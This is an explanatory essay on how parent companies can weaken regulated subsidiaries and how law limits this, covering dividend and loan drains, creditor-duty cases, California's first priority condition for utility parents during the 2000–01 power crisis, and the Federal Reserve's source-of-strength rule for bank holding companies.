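# Making parent companies support regulated subsidiaries: capital duties, payment limits and ring-fencing, from banks and utilities to AI developers

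## How a corporate group can weaken a regulated subsidiary

Banks, insurers and power utilities often belong to larger corporate groups. Each is a separate company, but another company, the parent or holding company, owns its shares and so controls it. The controlled company is a subsidiary, or a regulated subsidiary if a public authority supervises it. Its affiliates are the parent and any other companies under the same control. The authority supervises the subsidiary, but the parent may make the decisions that matter most to the subsidiary's finances. Lawmakers, regulators and courts have developed tools to address this problem, including limits on the dividends a parent may collect and promises it gives in return for permission to buy a utility. The same problem can arise with AI developers, whose laboratories and safety teams may sit inside groups that have other uses for the money.

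A parent controls a subsidiary through the subsidiary's board. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the managers and decide how much to pay out in dividends. A parent that holds all the shares chooses all the directors, and it may well choose its own executives for these seats.

### Capital, liquidity and a dividend of 6

Suppose a subsidiary has assets of 100 and debts of 90. The difference of 10 is its capital. This is the owners' money in the company, and it absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The board votes to pay a dividend of 6 to the parent, which is the only shareholder. Some months later the subsidiary loses 5 on bad loans.

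| | Without the dividend | With the dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Assets after the dividend | 100 | 94 |
| Assets after the loss of 5 | 95 | 89 |
| Debts | 90 | 90 |
| Capital left | 5 | −1 |

The subsidiary could survive either the dividend or the loss alone, but together they leave it with 89 to meet debts of 90, and it fails.

The parent now has 6 in cash and some worthless shares. Without the dividend, it would own shares worth 5, so it gains 1 and the creditors lose 1. If the subsidiary had lost 12 instead, the creditors would have been short by 2 without the dividend and by 8 with it, so the whole dividend of 6 would have been at their expense.

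The parent can keep the 6 because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company. Levitin's *Samson's Toupée* (2024), a law review article on the parents of US banks, compares their position to holding a call option, a right to buy something without any obligation to do so. An option gains value as the thing it covers becomes more volatile, so shareholders have a reason to like risk. With its capital down to 4, the invented subsidiary considers a bet that will win 10 or lose 10 with equal odds. The bet is worth nothing on average, but a win adds 10 to the parent's stake, while a loss costs the parent only 4 and leaves the other 6 to the creditors. On average, the parent therefore gains 3 and the creditors lose 3. At the original capital of 10, the parent would have borne the whole loss, and the bet would have offered it no advantage.

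Liquidity is the money a company can obtain in time to pay its debts when they fall due. A bank with plenty of capital can still fail if its assets are tied up in thirty-year loans and its depositors want their money immediately. Lawyers therefore distinguish balance-sheet insolvency, where debts exceed assets, from cash-flow insolvency, where a company cannot pay its debts on time.

### Taking money out and refusing to put it in

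A subsidiary can move money to its parent, which is called upstreaming, without paying a dividend. It can pay the parent fees, sell it an asset for less than it is worth, or lend to it. A loan is the least noticeable of these. If the hypothetical subsidiary lends its parent 6, its capital stays at 10 on paper because the parent's promise to repay counts as an asset. But the cash has gone, and the promise is worth 6 only while the parent can pay. *Back to the Parent* (Havard, 1995) describes a drain that occurs only in groups that own several banks. As one bank weakens, a healthy sister bank withdraws the deposits it had placed there, and the federal deposit insurance fund absorbs the loss.

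Regulators try to stop a group from weakening a regulated subsidiary by limiting dividends and loans to affiliates, and by requiring ring-fences, which are rules and structures that keep the subsidiary's money, management and debts separate from the rest of the group. A court can sometimes reverse a payment already made as a voidable transfer, meaning one that left the payer too weak to meet its debts.

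None of this helps when the parent does nothing. The failed subsidiary in the example owes 1 more than its assets are worth, and its parent has 6. Suppose the parent puts back 5, restoring the subsidiary's capital to 4. It would be paying 5 for shares worth 4, because the first 1 covers the creditors' losses. Unless the business has prospects that the balance sheet leaves out, a parent acting in its own interest will not put in the money.

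To make a parent support its subsidiary, someone has to put a duty on the parent itself. The duty may come from a statute or regulation, like the US rule that a bank's parent must serve as a source of financial strength for the bank. It may also be a condition the company accepts in return for a regulator's approval, or a guarantee in which the parent promises to pay the subsidiary's debts or keep its capital at a set level. Regulators can also order the subsidiary's directors to stop paying dividends, or order the parent's directors to send money to the subsidiary. A lawsuit against a parent for mismanaging its subsidiary recovers money, if any, only after the damage is done.

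It is generally harder for a regulator to make a parent put money into a subsidiary than to keep money there. The regulator can block a payment out using its power over the subsidiary it already supervises, but forcing a payment in requires power over the parent, which may answer to a different authority or have no money left. US bank regulators have blurred this distinction for decades, and Levitin finds it still unsettled whether a parent's duty to be a "source of strength" requires it to rescue its bank or only to avoid draining the bank's resources.

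### The default law

Without a special duty, a parent may refuse to support its subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court called it a general principle of corporate law that a parent is not liable for its subsidiaries' acts. The federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up a chemical plant that its defunct subsidiary had run. A trial judge had found CPC liable, partly because it selected the subsidiary's board and filled executive posts with its own people. The justices thought these facts showed little more than ownership. Courts can still hold a parent liable if it misuses the corporate form, most notably for fraud, or if it runs the polluting operation itself. Legislatures can also remove a parent's protection from liability. Congress did so for pensions, Levitin notes, by making all companies under common control liable for a shortfall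 in any one company's traditional pension plan.

Whether a parent may take money out of a subsidiary depends largely on what duties the subsidiary's directors owe and to whom. The Supreme Court of Delaware's decision in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* (1988) gives the parent wide freedom. Panhandle, a gas pipeline group, had announced that it would distribute the shares of Anadarko, its wholly owned oil and gas producer, to its own shareholders on October 1, 1986. The day before, Anadarko's board met to rewrite the contracts between the two companies. By Anadarko's account, the new terms required it, among other things, to accept less than ten cents on the dollar for Panhandle's past contract debts and to cover a possible liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state petroleum company. Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving the terms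 would breach a duty to the incoming shareholders. The board approved them by three votes to two, and all three directors in favor were Panhandle insiders, including its chief executive.

The court remarked on the "obvious one-sidedness" of the agreements but ruled for Panhandle. It held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, and Panhandle was the sole owner until the shares changed hands.

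The ruling makes some sense, because a sole shareholder has no fellow owners to cheat. But it depends on the creditors being safe, and later judges made that condition explicit. WilmerHale's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment* (2006), a law firm's note on the *Trenwick* case, reports that the board of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary may serve its parent, since "that is why they are created". Salazar's *Trenwick America* (2006) recounts that a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware ruled the same year that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary and its creditors.

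*BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, by Phillips, Arnold and Kok, describes the case of a Mr Dodd, a director of both West Mercia Safetywear and its parent, who moved £4,000 from West Mercia to the parent when both were insolvent. The parent could not repay the money, and in 1987 the English Court of Appeal found Dodd liable for disregarding the interests of West Mercia's creditors.

Cases are harder to judge when the subsidiary is still solvent, as in the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant) v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022). In May 2009 a company called AWA declared a €135 million dividend to its only shareholder, Sequana, and this cancelled almost all of a larger debt that Sequana owed AWA. AWA was solvent on both tests and had followed the statutory rules on dividends, but it faced a pollution bill of uncertain size. It went into insolvent administration in October 2018. BTI,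 which had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for the money.

All five justices rejected the claim, but they also set out the creditor duty. The duty begins once a company is insolvent or close to it, or once it will probably end up in liquidation or administration without enough to pay its debts. From then on, its directors must treat the creditors' interests as part of the company's interests. Those interests carry more weight as the company's position worsens, and they become paramount once insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable. The duty can apply to a dividend that is otherwise lawful, and shareholders cannot excuse a breach. Directors owe the duty to the company, not to individual creditors. A real risk of insolvency at some future date does not trigger the duty, and AWA faced only that risk in May 2009.

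Creditors had more success with a different claim in the same litigation. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the Court of Appeal concluded in 2019 that an otherwise lawful dividend was a transaction defrauding creditors under the Insolvency Act. That claim depends on the payer's purpose, which creditors have to prove.

Delaware's courts wait longer than British courts to recognise a duty to creditors. Morgan Lewis' *Fleshing Out Creditor Derivative Standing in Delaware* quotes a 2015 ruling by Vice Chancellor Travis Laster that no "zone of insolvency" has any bearing on directors' duties there. In the invented example, if the 6 came out of past profits, the directors would probably have been within their rights in either place, because they left capital of 4 and foresaw no particular loss. A duty to creditors arose only after the parent had the money.

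### Who bears the loss

Limited liability lets many small investors pool their money in a business that none of them runs. Without it, Levitin points out, share buyers would have to worry about the other shareholders' wealth, since creditors would pursue whoever could pay, and shares would be much harder to trade. Little of this applies to a parent that owns all of a subsidiary, whose shares do not trade. Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, conclude that legal separation between companies in a group offers fewer potential benefits than the separation between a company and its investors, often at a higher cost.

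Keeping companies in a group legally separate still has benefits, though. It can simplify a bankruptcy and lower the cost of lending, because a lender to a power utility can study the utility and ignore the parent's other businesses. Hansmann and Squire add tax advantages, regulatory compliance and the convenience of keeping a bundle of contracts together in one company. Levitin, who wants bank parents to guarantee all of their banks' debts, concedes that this would raise the cost of capital for banks that have parents. A regulator who wants to keep a bank's assets out of reach of its affiliates' creditors also relies on the same legal separation that protects the parent.

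The harm to a subsidiary's creditors depends largely on whether they could negotiate terms. A commercial lender who distrusts a thinly capitalised subsidiary can charge more, ban dividends in the loan contract or insist on the parent's guarantee. Depositors can do none of this. Levitin describes them as unable to judge a bank's risks from outside, lacking the power to negotiate, and wanting a safe place for their money rather than an investment. When their bank fails, panic can spread to other banks. Deposit insurance protects depositors, but it moves the loss to the insurance fund and, if the fund runs out, to taxpayers. Havard, writing after more than a thousand US banks and savings institutions failed between 1985 and 1992, saw this as the reason Congress had turned to parents' guarantees.

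Some evidence suggests that parents behave differently when others bear the loss. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses the 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling as an experiment. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts had made parents pay for a subsidiary's clean-up merely because they controlled it, or could have, while others already applied a narrower test. In the five years after it, plants in the regions where parents gained protection raised their toxic releases to the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the rest. These plants did not produce more, but they cut back by 15 to 17 per cent on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution, and the effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The study compares plants owned by the same parent in different regions, so differences between good and bad owners cannot easily explain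 the result. It is less certain how far the result carries over to banks, which supervisors watch all the time.

A utility's customers are in a different position because most of them are not its creditors. A parent can withhold maintenance money for years and let the lines decay while the utility stays solvent and pays its lenders on time, so the creditor duty is never triggered. A promise from the parent about investment would help those customers, and a regulator is best placed to extract one when the parent needs the regulator's permission for something.

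## Duties accepted as a condition of approval: the California utilities

California's three large investor-owned electric utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), Southern California Edison (Edison) and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), needed such permission when they reorganised in the 1980s and 1990s. Each wanted a new parent company that would own both the utility and the group's unregulated businesses. The California Public Utilities Commission, which sets the utilities' rates, agreed on conditions. One of them, the first priority condition, required each parent's board to put the utility's capital requirements first. When power prices soared in 2000, the utilities ran short of cash. Their parents apparently sent them none, and a long dispute began over what the boards had promised.

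### How the parents came to accept the conditions

Each reorganisation was a reverse triangular merger, in which the utility's shareholders swapped their shares for shares in the new parent and the utility became the parent's wholly owned subsidiary. The Commission could refuse a reorganisation because section 854 of the state's Public Utilities Code forbids anyone to take control of a utility without the Commission's authorisation. Section 818 forbids a utility to issue shares or long-term debt without the Commission's approval, and section 819 lets the Commission attach whatever conditions it considers reasonable and necessary.

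SDG&E applied first, in 1985, according to Presiding Justice Jones's (2004) opinion for the California Court of Appeal in *PG&E Corp. v. Public Utilities Commission*. The Commission approved the plan in 1986 subject to 20 conditions, but SDG&E would not accept some of them and dropped the plan for most of a decade. The first priority condition dates from that proceeding, where SDG&E proposed it, at least in part, as an alternative to a tighter limit on dividends. Kenneth Chew, a witness for the Commission's staff, had warned that the parent's other businesses might drain the utility, and he wanted to restrict the utility's dividends. SDG&E's witness Stephen Edwards offered the company's own conditions instead. According to the Commission's later account, he said they would let SDG&E keep paying dividends in bad times while giving it first call on equity capital.

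Edison won approval in January 1988 on condition that its board and its parent's board give first priority to the utility's capital requirements "as determined to be necessary to meet its obligation to serve", meaning its duty to supply its service territory. SDG&E, which applied again in 1994 and won approval in 1995, accepted a condition with nearly the same wording, as did PG&E in 1996.

After an audit, the Commission revised PG&E's condition in 1999. The revised condition gave first priority to capital requirements "determined to be necessary and prudent to meet the obligation to serve". It also covered money needed "to operate the utility in a prudent and efficient manner", an addition that Commission staff had proposed and PG&E had accepted. The duty now fell only on the board of the parent, PG&E Corporation. None of the versions specified an amount, defined capital, or identified who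 would determine the requirements.

Each utility also had to set its dividends as though it were a comparable company with no parent. It had to keep a balanced capital structure, meaning the mix of shareholders' money and debt that the Commission finds reasonable when it sets rates. Under the 1986 terms, SDG&E could not guarantee its parent's or affiliates' debts without the Commission's consent.

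The Commission judged the later applications by a test it called ratepayer indifference, meaning that the new structure should leave customers neither better nor worse off. A 1989 amendment to section 854 had introduced a harder test, which required applicants to show that customers would benefit. The Commission avoided that test by treating the SDG&E and PG&E plans as share issues under section 818, reasoning that actual control of the utilities would not change.

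Before a parent company could be formed, the California Public Utilities Commission required the companies' boards to pass resolutions accepting the conditions and to file them, which they did. In the 1980s SDG&E had offered something firmer, a contract with its parent that named the Commission as a third-party beneficiary, entitled to sue to enforce it. The Commission thought this unnecessary because anyone who sought approval under section 854 had to submit to its authority anyway. Commissioner Donald Vial was less confident. Dissenting from the Edison approval in 1988, he warned that power over the utility was passing to a company the Commission could reach only through the conditions.

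### The power crisis of 2000 and 2001

California opened its wholesale power market to competition in the 1990s. A state law, AB 1890, froze retail rates at their level of June 10, 1996, for a transition period that could last until March 2002. The freeze helped the utilities at first because their rates exceeded their costs. Legislators intended the surplus to pay off old investments whose costs the utilities could not have recovered under competition.

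The utilities meanwhile paid large sums to their parents. PG&E paid most of its share by buying back its own stock from PG&E Corp., which moves cash out of a subsidiary just as a dividend does. The figures below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Modifying Interim Opinion Decision 02-01-039 and Denying Rehearing, as Modified* (2002).

| Utility | Parent | Paid to the parent, 1998 to September 2000 | Of this, July to September 2000 |
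|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | PG&E Corporation | About $3.9 billion ($1.1 billion in dividends, $2.8 billion in share repurchases) | $125 million |
| Edison | Edison International | About $2 billion | Over $90 million |
| SDG&E | Sempra Energy | At least $763 million | At least $200 million |

In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices rose sharply. Utilities with frozen rates could not pass the increase on, so they lost money on the power they sold. Federal regulators were slow to cap the wholesale price, and the Commission did not raise retail rates until January 2001, at first only on an interim basis. The utilities made the last payments in the table during this period.

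On April 3, 2001, the California Public Utilities Commission opened an investigation into all three groups. As far as it could tell, no parent had put any capital into its utility since prices began to rise, even as the utilities warned of imminent bankruptcy. The Commission told the parents to explain why this did not breach the first priority condition, and asked each utility whether it had ever demanded money from its parent. It also suspected that the earlier payments had broken the rule on dividends. Three days later, PG&E filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the parents denied any impropriety and pointed out that the Commission's previous audits had found no wrongdoing.

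### The dispute over "capital"

The utilities needed cash to pay for electricity, but the companies said that the condition did not cover cash. PG&E Corp. said that its board had to prefer the utility's investments to others, provided that they could earn a reasonable return. Edison said that the duty covered only funds for plant and equipment. SDG&E went further and said that its parent only had to let it keep enough of its own earnings to invest in its system, so the parent would never have to put in any money.

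The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion on Meaning of First Priority Condition*, which three of the five commissioners supported on January 9, 2002, rejected all of these readings. It took capital to mean any money or property with which a company carries on its business, including working capital, the cash and supplies needed for day-to-day operations. This is much broader than the owners' loss-absorbing stake. If a shortage of any type of capital threatened the utility's service, the parent had to put the utility ahead of every competing use of its funds, and in some circumstances it had to pay money into the utility.

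The Commission relied on old cases, one from 1889, in which courts had defined "capital" broadly. PG&E Corp. objected that in utility regulation the word has a technical meaning, tied to the debt and equity on which a utility earns its return. The objection has some merit, since utility lawyers wrote the condition for a utility regulator. But the Commission had a better argument, because another condition already required a balanced capital structure. If first priority meant only that the utility should keep its approved share of equity, the Commission had imposed the same duty twice.

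The testimony from the original proceedings was mixed. Edwards, for SDG&E, had spoken of equity capital, and an Edison witness had promised the utility first priority on "all equity". PG&E had gone much further, telling the Commission that if the utility fell into financial distress and could not generate enough capital internally, the parent would be better placed to raise it. The broad reading was therefore easier to justify for PG&E Corp. than for the other two parent companies, but the Commission applied it to all three.

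Sempra, SDG&E's parent, argued that the words "as determined to be necessary" left the decision to its own board, and that the condition merely set a general policy for the directors. PG&E similarly argued that the utility's needs were entitled only to first "consideration". The Commission answered that the condition was mandatory, and that a duty subject to the parent's discretion would be little more than a suggestion. Sempra also argued that California company law leaves such decisions to directors. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a customers' group, replied that directors cannot agree to a deal and later use their duties to shareholders as a reason not to perform it.

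The parents had an argument that was more awkward for the Commission, based on its own test of ratepayer indifference. If PG&E had remained without a parent, nobody could have made its many shareholders contribute cash in a crisis. Requiring its one new shareholder, the parent, to do so would give customers a protection they had never had.

The Commission replied that the reorganisation had not only changed who owned the utility's shares but also moved the unregulated businesses from the utility to the parent, which increased the parent's ability to borrow and reduced the utility's. The utility then sent its earnings to the parent to finance businesses the utility no longer owned. The Commission argued that an infusion in hard times would only restore the utility to where it would otherwise have been. PG&E answered that customers never had any right to the unregulated assets. The Commission's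 reasoning explains why a parent should owe something, but it supports an obligation no greater than the value that had left the utility. In July 2002 the Commission said that the test did not make the parents guarantors, but it never set a limit on their duty.

PG&E Corp. also invoked the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. It argued that, unlike investment in plant, money for operating expenses offers no reasonable chance of a return, so an order to supply it would be a taking. The Commission answered that owners often put working capital into a struggling company because they hope to profit when it recovers. It added that the cases PG&E Corp. relied on protect regulated utilities from rates that are too low, and PG&E Corp. had maintained that it was not a utility.

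The Commission found a closer comparison in banking. In *Branch v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court had upheld a law that made Maine National Bank cover a loss of about $1 billion from the failure of a sister bank. The judges thought it reasonable to put such costs on companies that had profited from belonging to the group and had some control over its fortunes. PG&E Corp. called the case irrelevant. It does differ in one respect, because Congress had written the banks' liability into a statute, whereas the California parents were disputing the meaning of an undefined word. Some old railway cases that the Commission added in July fit more closely. In one from 1910, the US Supreme Court had held that a state may make a railway perform an obligation in its charter, even at a loss, as long as the railway keeps using the charter. The parents, too, had accepted an obligation in exchange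 for a power they were still using.

In a concurrence that the California Public Utilities Commission published with the decision, Geoffrey Brown, whose vote completed the majority of three, limited what he had agreed to. He accepted that the duty went beyond infrastructure and might require a group to defer a dividend when cash was short, or a parent to send money in an emergency that threatened service. But he did not think a parent had to keep funding its utility without limit if the Commission had failed to allow rates that covered the utility's costs. He wrote that the Commission had its own duty to set reasonable rates and could not use the condition to force utilities into bankruptcy.

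Edison made much the same point but blamed the regulator. The law entitles a utility to rates that cover its operating expenses, so Edison argued that it could need cash for them only if the regulator had failed. The Commission responded that the freeze came from a statute the utilities had lobbied for, and that PG&E had even told its shareholders it "developed" the law. This is a fair rebuke, but it does not refute the case for Brown's limit. Without some such limit, a regulator could hold rates below cost and make the parent cover the difference. The Commission accepted as much in July 2002, when it agreed with TURN that the condition was no substitute for rates that cover costs.

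In its January decision, the Commission also ruled that the condition forbade a parent to acquire its utility's assets for inadequate payment, or at any price if the loss would impair the utility's service. This ruling did not depend on the meaning of capital, because a power line is part of a utility's capital on any definition. PG&E and its parent, PG&E Corp., had proposed a bankruptcy plan that would move the utility's transmission lines, gas pipelines and power plants into new businesses under the parent. For the power plants, the utility would receive $200 million in cash and $1.9 billion in long-term notes, and the buyer would take over some liabilities. The Commission complained that it could not tell whether this was a fair price. It dismissed PG&E Corp. from the investigation so that the courts could deal with the plan, but left itself free to bring the company back.

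### Why the Commission could enforce the conditions

The parents also argued that the Commission was the wrong body to enforce the conditions against them, because it regulates utilities and they were not utilities. At first they appeared to deny that it could enforce the conditions at all. After it circulated a draft decision against them, they accepted that the conditions bound them, but only as a contract, so that the Commission would have to sue for breach in the superior court, California's ordinary trial court.

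The forum mattered because a superior court judge would decide what the parents had promised, with the California Public Utilities Commission as one of the litigants, whereas in its own proceeding the Commission would interpret the conditions itself, subject to review only by the appeal courts. The Commission asserted this power in January 2002 on several grounds. One, as it later summarised, was that companies cannot seek permission to form, enjoy the benefits and then challenge the regulator's authority to enforce the terms. In July it dropped its fairness arguments and relied on its statutes alone. Two commissioners had dissented on the issue in January, but no one did in July.

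The Court of Appeal ruled for the Commission on May 21, 2004. Jones began with the state constitution, which lets the legislature give the Commission powers beyond regulating utilities, as it had already done, for example, over mobile home parks. The parents' status therefore did not settle the matter, and the court had to decide whether the legislature had granted this particular power.

No statute expressly allowed the Commission to enforce conditions against a parent, but the parents conceded that sections 818, 819 and 854 allowed it to impose them. The court inferred a power to enforce the conditions, reasoning that a power to impose them would make little sense if it lapsed as soon as the Commission used it. The court found support in section 701, which lets the Commission do all things "necessary and convenient" in regulating utilities. Earlier judgments had stopped the Commission from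 using that section to defy an express command of the legislature, but the parents could identify none that forbade enforcement.

They had a precedent from 1950, when California's Supreme Court held that the Commission could not cap what a telephone company paid its parent, AT&T, for services, because the legislature had not addressed dealings between affiliates. The Court of Appeal distinguished that case because AT&T had accepted no conditions, and noted that the Supreme Court had cast serious doubt on it in 1983. PG&E Corp. also objected that it had not been a party to the 1996 proceeding. The court rejected this argument because a proceeding to approve a company's creation has to take place before the company exists.

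The judges then rejected the contract theory. Section 819 refers to conditions that the Commission itself considers necessary, and a company's consent to an order does not turn the order into a contract. They were also concerned that contract suits would conflict with section 1759, which bars trial courts from reviewing or interfering with the Commission's decisions, because a trial judge could rewrite the terms or find that no valid contract existed. The superior court would also enforce the condition against the parent while the Commission enforced the same condition against the utility.

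The court recognised only a narrow jurisdiction. Edison International had warned that the Commission might next claim power over everyone who did business with a utility. The court replied that most such firms have never agreed to conditions in an order approving their formation. A condition must also bear directly on the regulation of the utility. If an outsider once bought property from a utility and has no further dealings with it, the Commission could probably not pursue it over the terms of the sale. The Commission gained no general authority over the parents' other affairs. The court did not decide whether the Commission could add conditions afterwards, a power the Commission had claimed in January 2002 before withdrawing the claim.

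A regulator can therefore gain power over a company it doesn't normally regulate, as long as it has a statutory right to refuse something the company wants. It has to ask for everything it needs before it gives approval, because it may not be able to ask again.

### Why the court left the meaning open

The companies had also asked the court to throw out the Commission's reading of "capital". The court declined to rule because it found that the dispute was not ripe. California courts, like other US courts, avoid advisory opinions. To decide whether a challenge to an agency's decision is ripe, they ask whether the issue is definite enough to judge and whether delay would cause the challenger hardship.

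The issue failed on definiteness largely because of how the Commission had written its order. The Commission had found a duty to infuse capital "at least under certain circumstances" but had not said which. In the order itself, it declared only that the condition "does not preclude" such a requirement. Jones called the reading nebulous. Edison and its parent had asked how bad the utility's finances must be, for how long, and whether the parent must act if the shortfall consists of costs that the law requires the Commission to cover in rates. The companies raised these questions as reasons to strike the decision down, but the court took them as showing that there was not yet anything to review.

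To show hardship, Sempra said the decision was already making it harder to raise money, and Edison complained of operating in the dark. The court noted that none of the parents seemed to have done anything differently, and the Commission's own lawyer had said at the hearing that changing their conduct would be premature. PG&E Corp. had a better claim to hardship, because several plaintiffs were suing it in reliance on the Commission's reading, and section 1759 prevented the trial judge from questioning that reading. The court held that filing a lawsuit did not by itself make the issue ripe.

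The Court of Appeal affirmed the interpretation without endorsing it, and left the companies free to challenge it if the Commission ever found a breach. California's Supreme Court declined to review the case on September 1, 2004. The condition's vague wording thus protected the Commission's decision from being overturned, but it left the parents with no settled duty. If the condition had specified a minimum level of cash or equity, everyone would have known when the parent had to pay.

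### The Attorney General's suit and the settlement

On January 10, 2002, the day after the Commission's decision on capital, the state's Attorney General, Bill Lockyer, sued PG&E Corp. for unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sues Parent of Troubled PG&E* reported that he sought $600 million to $4 billion for customers and at least $500 million in penalties. Later accounts put the money at issue at $4 billion to $5 billion. According to the suit, PG&E passed $632 million to its parent in the first nine months of 2000, roughly a third of the cash it generated, while asking for emergency rate increases. The parent ended that year with about $307 million in cash. "Not a nickel went to try to rescue the child," Lockyer said. PG&E Corp. called the suit unwarranted, cited the clean audits again and accused him of trying to obstruct the bankruptcy plan. The City and County of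 San Francisco and a private plaintiff filed similar suits.

As the $307 million shows, most of the billions had already left the parent. A duty to send cash at the end of 2000 would have produced far less than the payments of the previous three years had taken out, so Lockyer mainly demanded the return of money already paid.

Lockyer had left the utility out of the suit, which Clark Kelso, a law school lecturer quoted at the time, thought might keep the case out of federal bankruptcy court. It did not, because the parties then fought over who owned the claim. If a parent wrongly takes money from its subsidiary, the subsidiary is the obvious victim, and a bankrupt subsidiary's legal claims come under the bankruptcy court. In October 2003 a federal district judge, Vaughn Walker, accepted this argument for the repayment claims and let only the claims for penalties and an injunction go ahead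 in state court.

PG&E's case shows that leaving such a claim with the subsidiary is a weak safeguard, because the company it would have to pursue is its owner. PG&E Corporation's *Form 8-K* (2004), a notice to investors, disclosed that when the utility's reorganisation plan took effect on April 12, 2004, the utility released its parent and the parent's directors from any claim for repayment.

In December 2003, the utility, the parent and the Commission signed PG&E Corporation's *Settlement Agreement* (2003) to end the bankruptcy. The Commission agreed to release all claims against both companies over their conduct as a group during the crisis, with the release taking effect once the Commission's approval of the settlement could no longer be appealed. So when the Court of Appeal confirmed in May 2004 that the Commission could enforce the conditions, the Commission had already agreed not to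 enforce them against PG&E Corp. over the events that had started the case.

The Attorney General's suit continued after the settlement. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states overruled Walker by two votes to one, according to Electricity Forum's *Appeals court rules California can seek restitution from utility*, and allowed the state and the city to seek the money in the San Francisco trial court. PG&E Corp. maintained that the transfers had been routine and that any such claim was a matter between parent and subsidiary. In October 2006 the US Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal. The San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the refusal as the end of the company's federal appeals. More than four years after Lockyer filed the case, it was back in the court where he had started it, and the dispute had been about which court should hear it, not whether the payments broke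 the condition.

The Commission had found no parent in breach by the time of the 2004 judgment. In July 2002 it added a formal finding that it had made no final determination against anyone, and the settlement then prevented it from acting against PG&E Corp. over the crisis years. The conditions remained in force, and in November 2007 PG&E Corporation (2007) was still warning investors that its results could depend on how the Commission administered them.

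## The duty of a bank's parent to support the bank, and the orders behind it

The parents of US banks have a similar duty, but they never negotiated its wording. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises these parents, known in banking law as bank holding companies, and requires each to be a "source of strength" for its banks. The requirement began as one factor the Federal Reserve considered when deciding whether a company could buy a bank. By the late 1980s the Federal Reserve was treating it as a permanent obligation and trying to make parents pay. No court has settled whether the Federal Reserve can force them to do so.

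### From a test for applicants to a standing duty

Until the 1930s, Levitin explains, a shareholder in a failed national bank owed up to the face value of the shares on top of the price already paid for them, under a rule called double liability. If the shareholder was a parent company, the claim could pass through to the parent's own shareholders. The Banking Act of 1933 ended double liability for national banks and created federal deposit insurance in its place. It also required parents to get a permit from the Federal Reserve before voting their shares in many banks, and permit holders had to keep easily sold assets worth up to 25 per cent of the face value of those shares. But a parent that did not vote needed no permit, and by 1954 only 18 of the 114 known parents had one.

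The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required parents to get the Federal Reserve's approval for each additional bank they bought. Since 1966, a company has also needed approval to become a bank's parent. In every case, the Federal Reserve must consider the "financial and managerial resources and future prospects" of the companies and banks involved. Levitin finds that the members of Congress behind the Act worried about parents looting their banks. Their reports contain no complaint about parents refusing to help, and the Act limited dealings between banks and their affiliates but did not require parents to send their banks money.

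The Federal Reserve used the test to address both problems. In 1970 it objected to an applicant whose debts would have kept it from meeting its banks' emergency needs for capital. In 1972 it objected to another, Seilon, because the company could have repaired its own weak finances with dividends and management fees from the bank it wanted to buy. In another 1972 decision, it wrote that a parent should be a source of strength for its banks "rather than vice versa". It occasionally made support a term of the approval, but Levitin notes that, apart from such agreements, the Federal Reserve never claimed in these years that a parent owed its bank anything after the approval.

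The US Supreme Court upheld the test in *Board of Governors v. First Lincolnwood Corp.* (1978), rejecting a lower court's ruling that the Federal Reserve could turn down a financially weak applicant only if the deal itself caused the weakness or made it worse. The justices reasoned that the lower court's rule would require the Federal Reserve to approve a company with corrupt managers as long as the deal made them no more corrupt. They added in a footnote that they were not giving the Federal Reserve day-to-day authority over banks, and that it was only preventing the formation of an unsound company.

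In January 1984 the Federal Reserve published a revision of Regulation Y, its main set of rules for banks' parents. Under the new text, a parent "shall serve as a source of financial and managerial strength to its subsidiary banks". The Federal Reserve presented this as existing policy, but Levitin objects that it was new. When a company applies, the regulator examines its finances once, whereas the regulation implied that the company had to keep supporting its bank for as long as it owned it.

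A policy statement of April 24, 1987, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Unsound Banking Practices*, said that a parent should "stand ready to use available resources" to supply capital when its bank is in trouble, and should keep enough borrowing capacity to raise more. If a parent could help its failing bank but did not, the Federal Reserve would generally treat the refusal as an unsafe and unsound practice, a violation of Regulation Y, or both. The Federal Reserve reserved the right to make exceptions and did not specify how much capital a parent should supply.

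The Federal Reserve argued that a company that owns a bank gains access to federally insured deposits and central bank loans, and so owes the bank support in return. The California Commission reasoned in much the same way about the utilities' parents, but those companies had accepted a written condition before they received anything, whereas many banks' parents had won approval before the Federal Reserve announced the duty. To show that Congress agreed with it, the Federal Reserve cited a passage in *First Lincolnwood* that quotes a Senate report on the need for parents to be a source of strength. The passage is on the same page of the judgment as the footnote disclaiming day-to-day authority.

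### How a cease-and-desist order works

To enforce the duty, the Federal Reserve can seek a cease-and-desist order under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. It begins by serving the company with a notice of charges. The legal grounds for charges include violating a law, rule or regulation, engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, and breaking a written agreement with the regulator or a condition that the regulator attached in writing to an approval. The company can contest the charges at a hearing or consent to an order without one.

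An order can require a company to stop what it is doing and to take "affirmative action". The second power matters more here, because a parent that withholds money is failing to act. Only the Federal Reserve can bring such a case against a bank's parent. The bank itself may have a different supervisor, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund and supervises many state-chartered banks.

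Regulators can fine a company or its directors for each day of a violation. According to Havard, Congress set three levels of fine in 1989, with maximums of $5,000, $25,000 and $1 million a day. For an institution, the highest maximum was $1 million or 1 per cent of its total assets a day, whichever was less. Regulators have since raised the figures for inflation.

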